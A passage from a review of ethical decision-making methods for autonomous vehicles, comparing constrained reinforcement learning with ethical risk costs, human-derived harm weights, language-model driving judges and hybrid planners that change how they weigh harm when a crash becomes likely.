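Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use nearly the same risk costs to train a driving program. (Earlier sections cite this work under another title, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*.) They don't add the ethical cost to the reward. The program maximises its reward J(π) while keeping the expected total ethical cost D(π) below a limit η:

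max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of [ J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η) ]

Here π is the policy and λ is the weight on ethical cost. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, so somebody has to choose the limit but not λ.

The program trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo vehicles, and the researchers tested it on 75 others. These are average risks on a scale from 0 to 1, with the strictest limit of 0.6 for the two versions that had one:

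| Version | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: no risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish: cost for the AV's risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical: cost for everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the improvement comes from counting risk at all. Switching from the standard planner to the selfish one cuts the risk to others by three quarters, and switching to the ethical planner, which counts everyone's risk, removes about a quarter of what is left. The standard deviation of the ethical planner's results (0.074) is as large as their average, so the second reduction is less certain than the first.

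Li and Okhrin's conclusion that protecting others also protects the AV holds at the two stricter limits but not at the loosest, where the ethical version had a higher risk to itself than the selfish one (0.031 against 0.025). The training method also affected the results. In a variant without a memory of earlier moments, the ethical cost led to more risk for others than the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158).

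In one test scene, the AV was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense traffic in the opposite lane. The standard version tried to overtake with very little room, while the full ethical version stayed behind. No collision was inevitable, so a deliberation stage would have played no part. However, the risk calculation used the pedestrians' and cyclists' true future paths with some random noise added, and a car on the road wouldn't have access to those paths.

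### Weights from people's choices

Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation from Utrecht, tries to derive the weights from human judgements. It uses "augmented utilitarianism", which treats harm as an experience involving an agent, an action and a vulnerable person, instead of counting only physical results. Gros took a set of morally relevant attributes from ethical theory and tested them in user studies. In a further experiment, people chose between options that differed in these attributes, and a multinomial logit model turned the choices into weights. In such a model, each option has a score V, the weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability that someone chooses option i is

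P(i) = e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j)

The fitted score becomes the AV's ethical goal function. Gros presents this as a demonstration that integration into a real-time system is feasible.

The user studies also found that people's moral priorities shifted between situations, and that immersive formats such as 3D video made them focus more on outcomes. This makes the weights hard to choose, because they may depend on whether designers show people a text or a video, and neither format is obviously right.

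In a 2024 article, Gros and co-authors argued for combining neural networks with an explicit goal function that people can inspect and change. They doubted that a system based on deep learning alone gives humans meaningful control, because its priorities stay implicit.

### Language models as judges and drivers

Some recent systems let a language model make the decision. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving model that looks up written principles and historical cases from Confucian thought while it drives. Its designers wanted to avoid turning these values into numerical rewards, and they consider dilemma studies of limited use for continuous driving.

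*CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether giving human reasons to a model that processes images and text changes its decision about overtaking a cyclist on a no-passing road. The model decides with and without a list of reasons such as safety, legality and comfort. The researchers then vary the time to collision with oncoming traffic, the presence of a car behind and the passenger's hurry. Comparing the model's decisions is more informative than asking it to explain them afterwards.

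*SARAD* (2026) comes closest to a dilemma detector. One language model chooses a manoeuvre every second, and a smaller one gives each candidate a collision score between 0 and 1. If the score crosses a fixed threshold, a rule-based fallback overrides the choice. This hard switch has the usual threshold problem, but the fallback is meant to prevent accidents rather than decide who is harmed in them.

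*The Ethical Decision Head* is in effect a separate stage that learns its rule from human feedback. Its evaluation covers 200 human-annotated collision scenarios, which is few for a component meant to handle unforeseen crashes.

Other tests only ask the models to judge written crash cases. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to two specially trained models and GPT-4o, running 200 sessions per study with each. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such judgements change with model size, even after controlling for model family and reasoning ability. These tests state the dilemma in advance, so they can't show whether a model would recognise one on the road.

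A vision-language model may also judge a dilemma differently when it is shown as an image rather than described in text. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the same dilemmas as text and as game-like images, and finds that images distract the models from moral considerations and that safety training on text doesn't prevent this. A model that passed a written test could therefore behave differently when given camera images, which is a strong reason not to let such a model choose between people in a crash.

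### What a separate stage still offers

The best defence of the separate stage is that people can inspect it. Its rules are short formulas, and it could record its inputs each time it runs. Li and Okhrin's program is harder to inspect because training has spread the ethical cost through a neural network. The advantage is smaller over Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which also uses explicit formulas and has published code. But in that planner, changing a comfort weight can alter who bears the risk without anyone noticing.

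Inspection matters more if the public is to choose the rule. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a recent book in which Paulo and Kirchmair insist that the people must decide whom to save and whom to kill. Citizens could debate a rule for unavoidable crashes more easily than a set of weights for every manoeuvre, but that rule would cover only a tiny share of the risk that AVs distribute.

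A second reply is that the separate stage keeps comparisons between people out of ordinary driving. This is a good reason to exclude rankings by age or status from ordinary driving, but not injury risk, which the Munich planner compares without using any personal features except responsibility. AVEthics itself lost this advantage with the 2023 weights.

### Combining the two

The Munich planner is already partly a hybrid, because it drops comfort and progress when no fully valid trajectory exists. Unlike AVEthics, it uses the same risk formula in both cases. If it wrongly finds no fully valid trajectory, the AV may slow down or stop unnecessarily, but the planner still ranks a low-risk path above a crash.

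| Design | Ordinary driving | When no acceptable action is left |
|---|---|---|
| AVEthics, 2020 | Same penalty for every collision | Separate rule based on harm |
| AVEthics, 2023 | Penalties weighted by valence | Separate rule based on harm and valence |
| Geisslinger and colleagues | Risk, comfort and progress | Same risk formula, without comfort and progress |
| *SARAD* | Language model chooses | Rule-based fallback |

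Designers could also make the switch gradual. Let R_min be the lowest risk that any candidate offers and R_max the maximum acceptable risk. The planner could multiply the comfort and mobility costs by

k = 1 − R_min / R_max

and set k to zero whenever R_min is above R_max. With R_max at 0.01, progress would count for 10% of its usual weight when the safest path has a risk of 0.009, and for nothing above 0.01. All candidates must share the same k. If each had its own, a riskier path would look better because its lost time would count for less.

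Such a hybrid would account for harm even before a dilemma arises. It would also keep the sound part of the case for a separate stage, which is that progress shouldn't affect the choice in a dilemma. Explicit bans, such as one on ranking people by age, could apply throughout.

Nobody seems to have compared a separate stage with continuous weighing on the same scenarios. De Moura and colleagues compared three deliberation rules in one street scene. Geisslinger and colleagues used selfish and standard planners as baselines, Li and Okhrin used variants of their own program, and Tolksdorf and colleagues compared different perspectives on risk. A fair comparison would give both designs the same predictions and harm formula, so they differed only in when harm counts. It would also need other road users who react to the AV, and scenes where a collision looks unavoidable but isn't.
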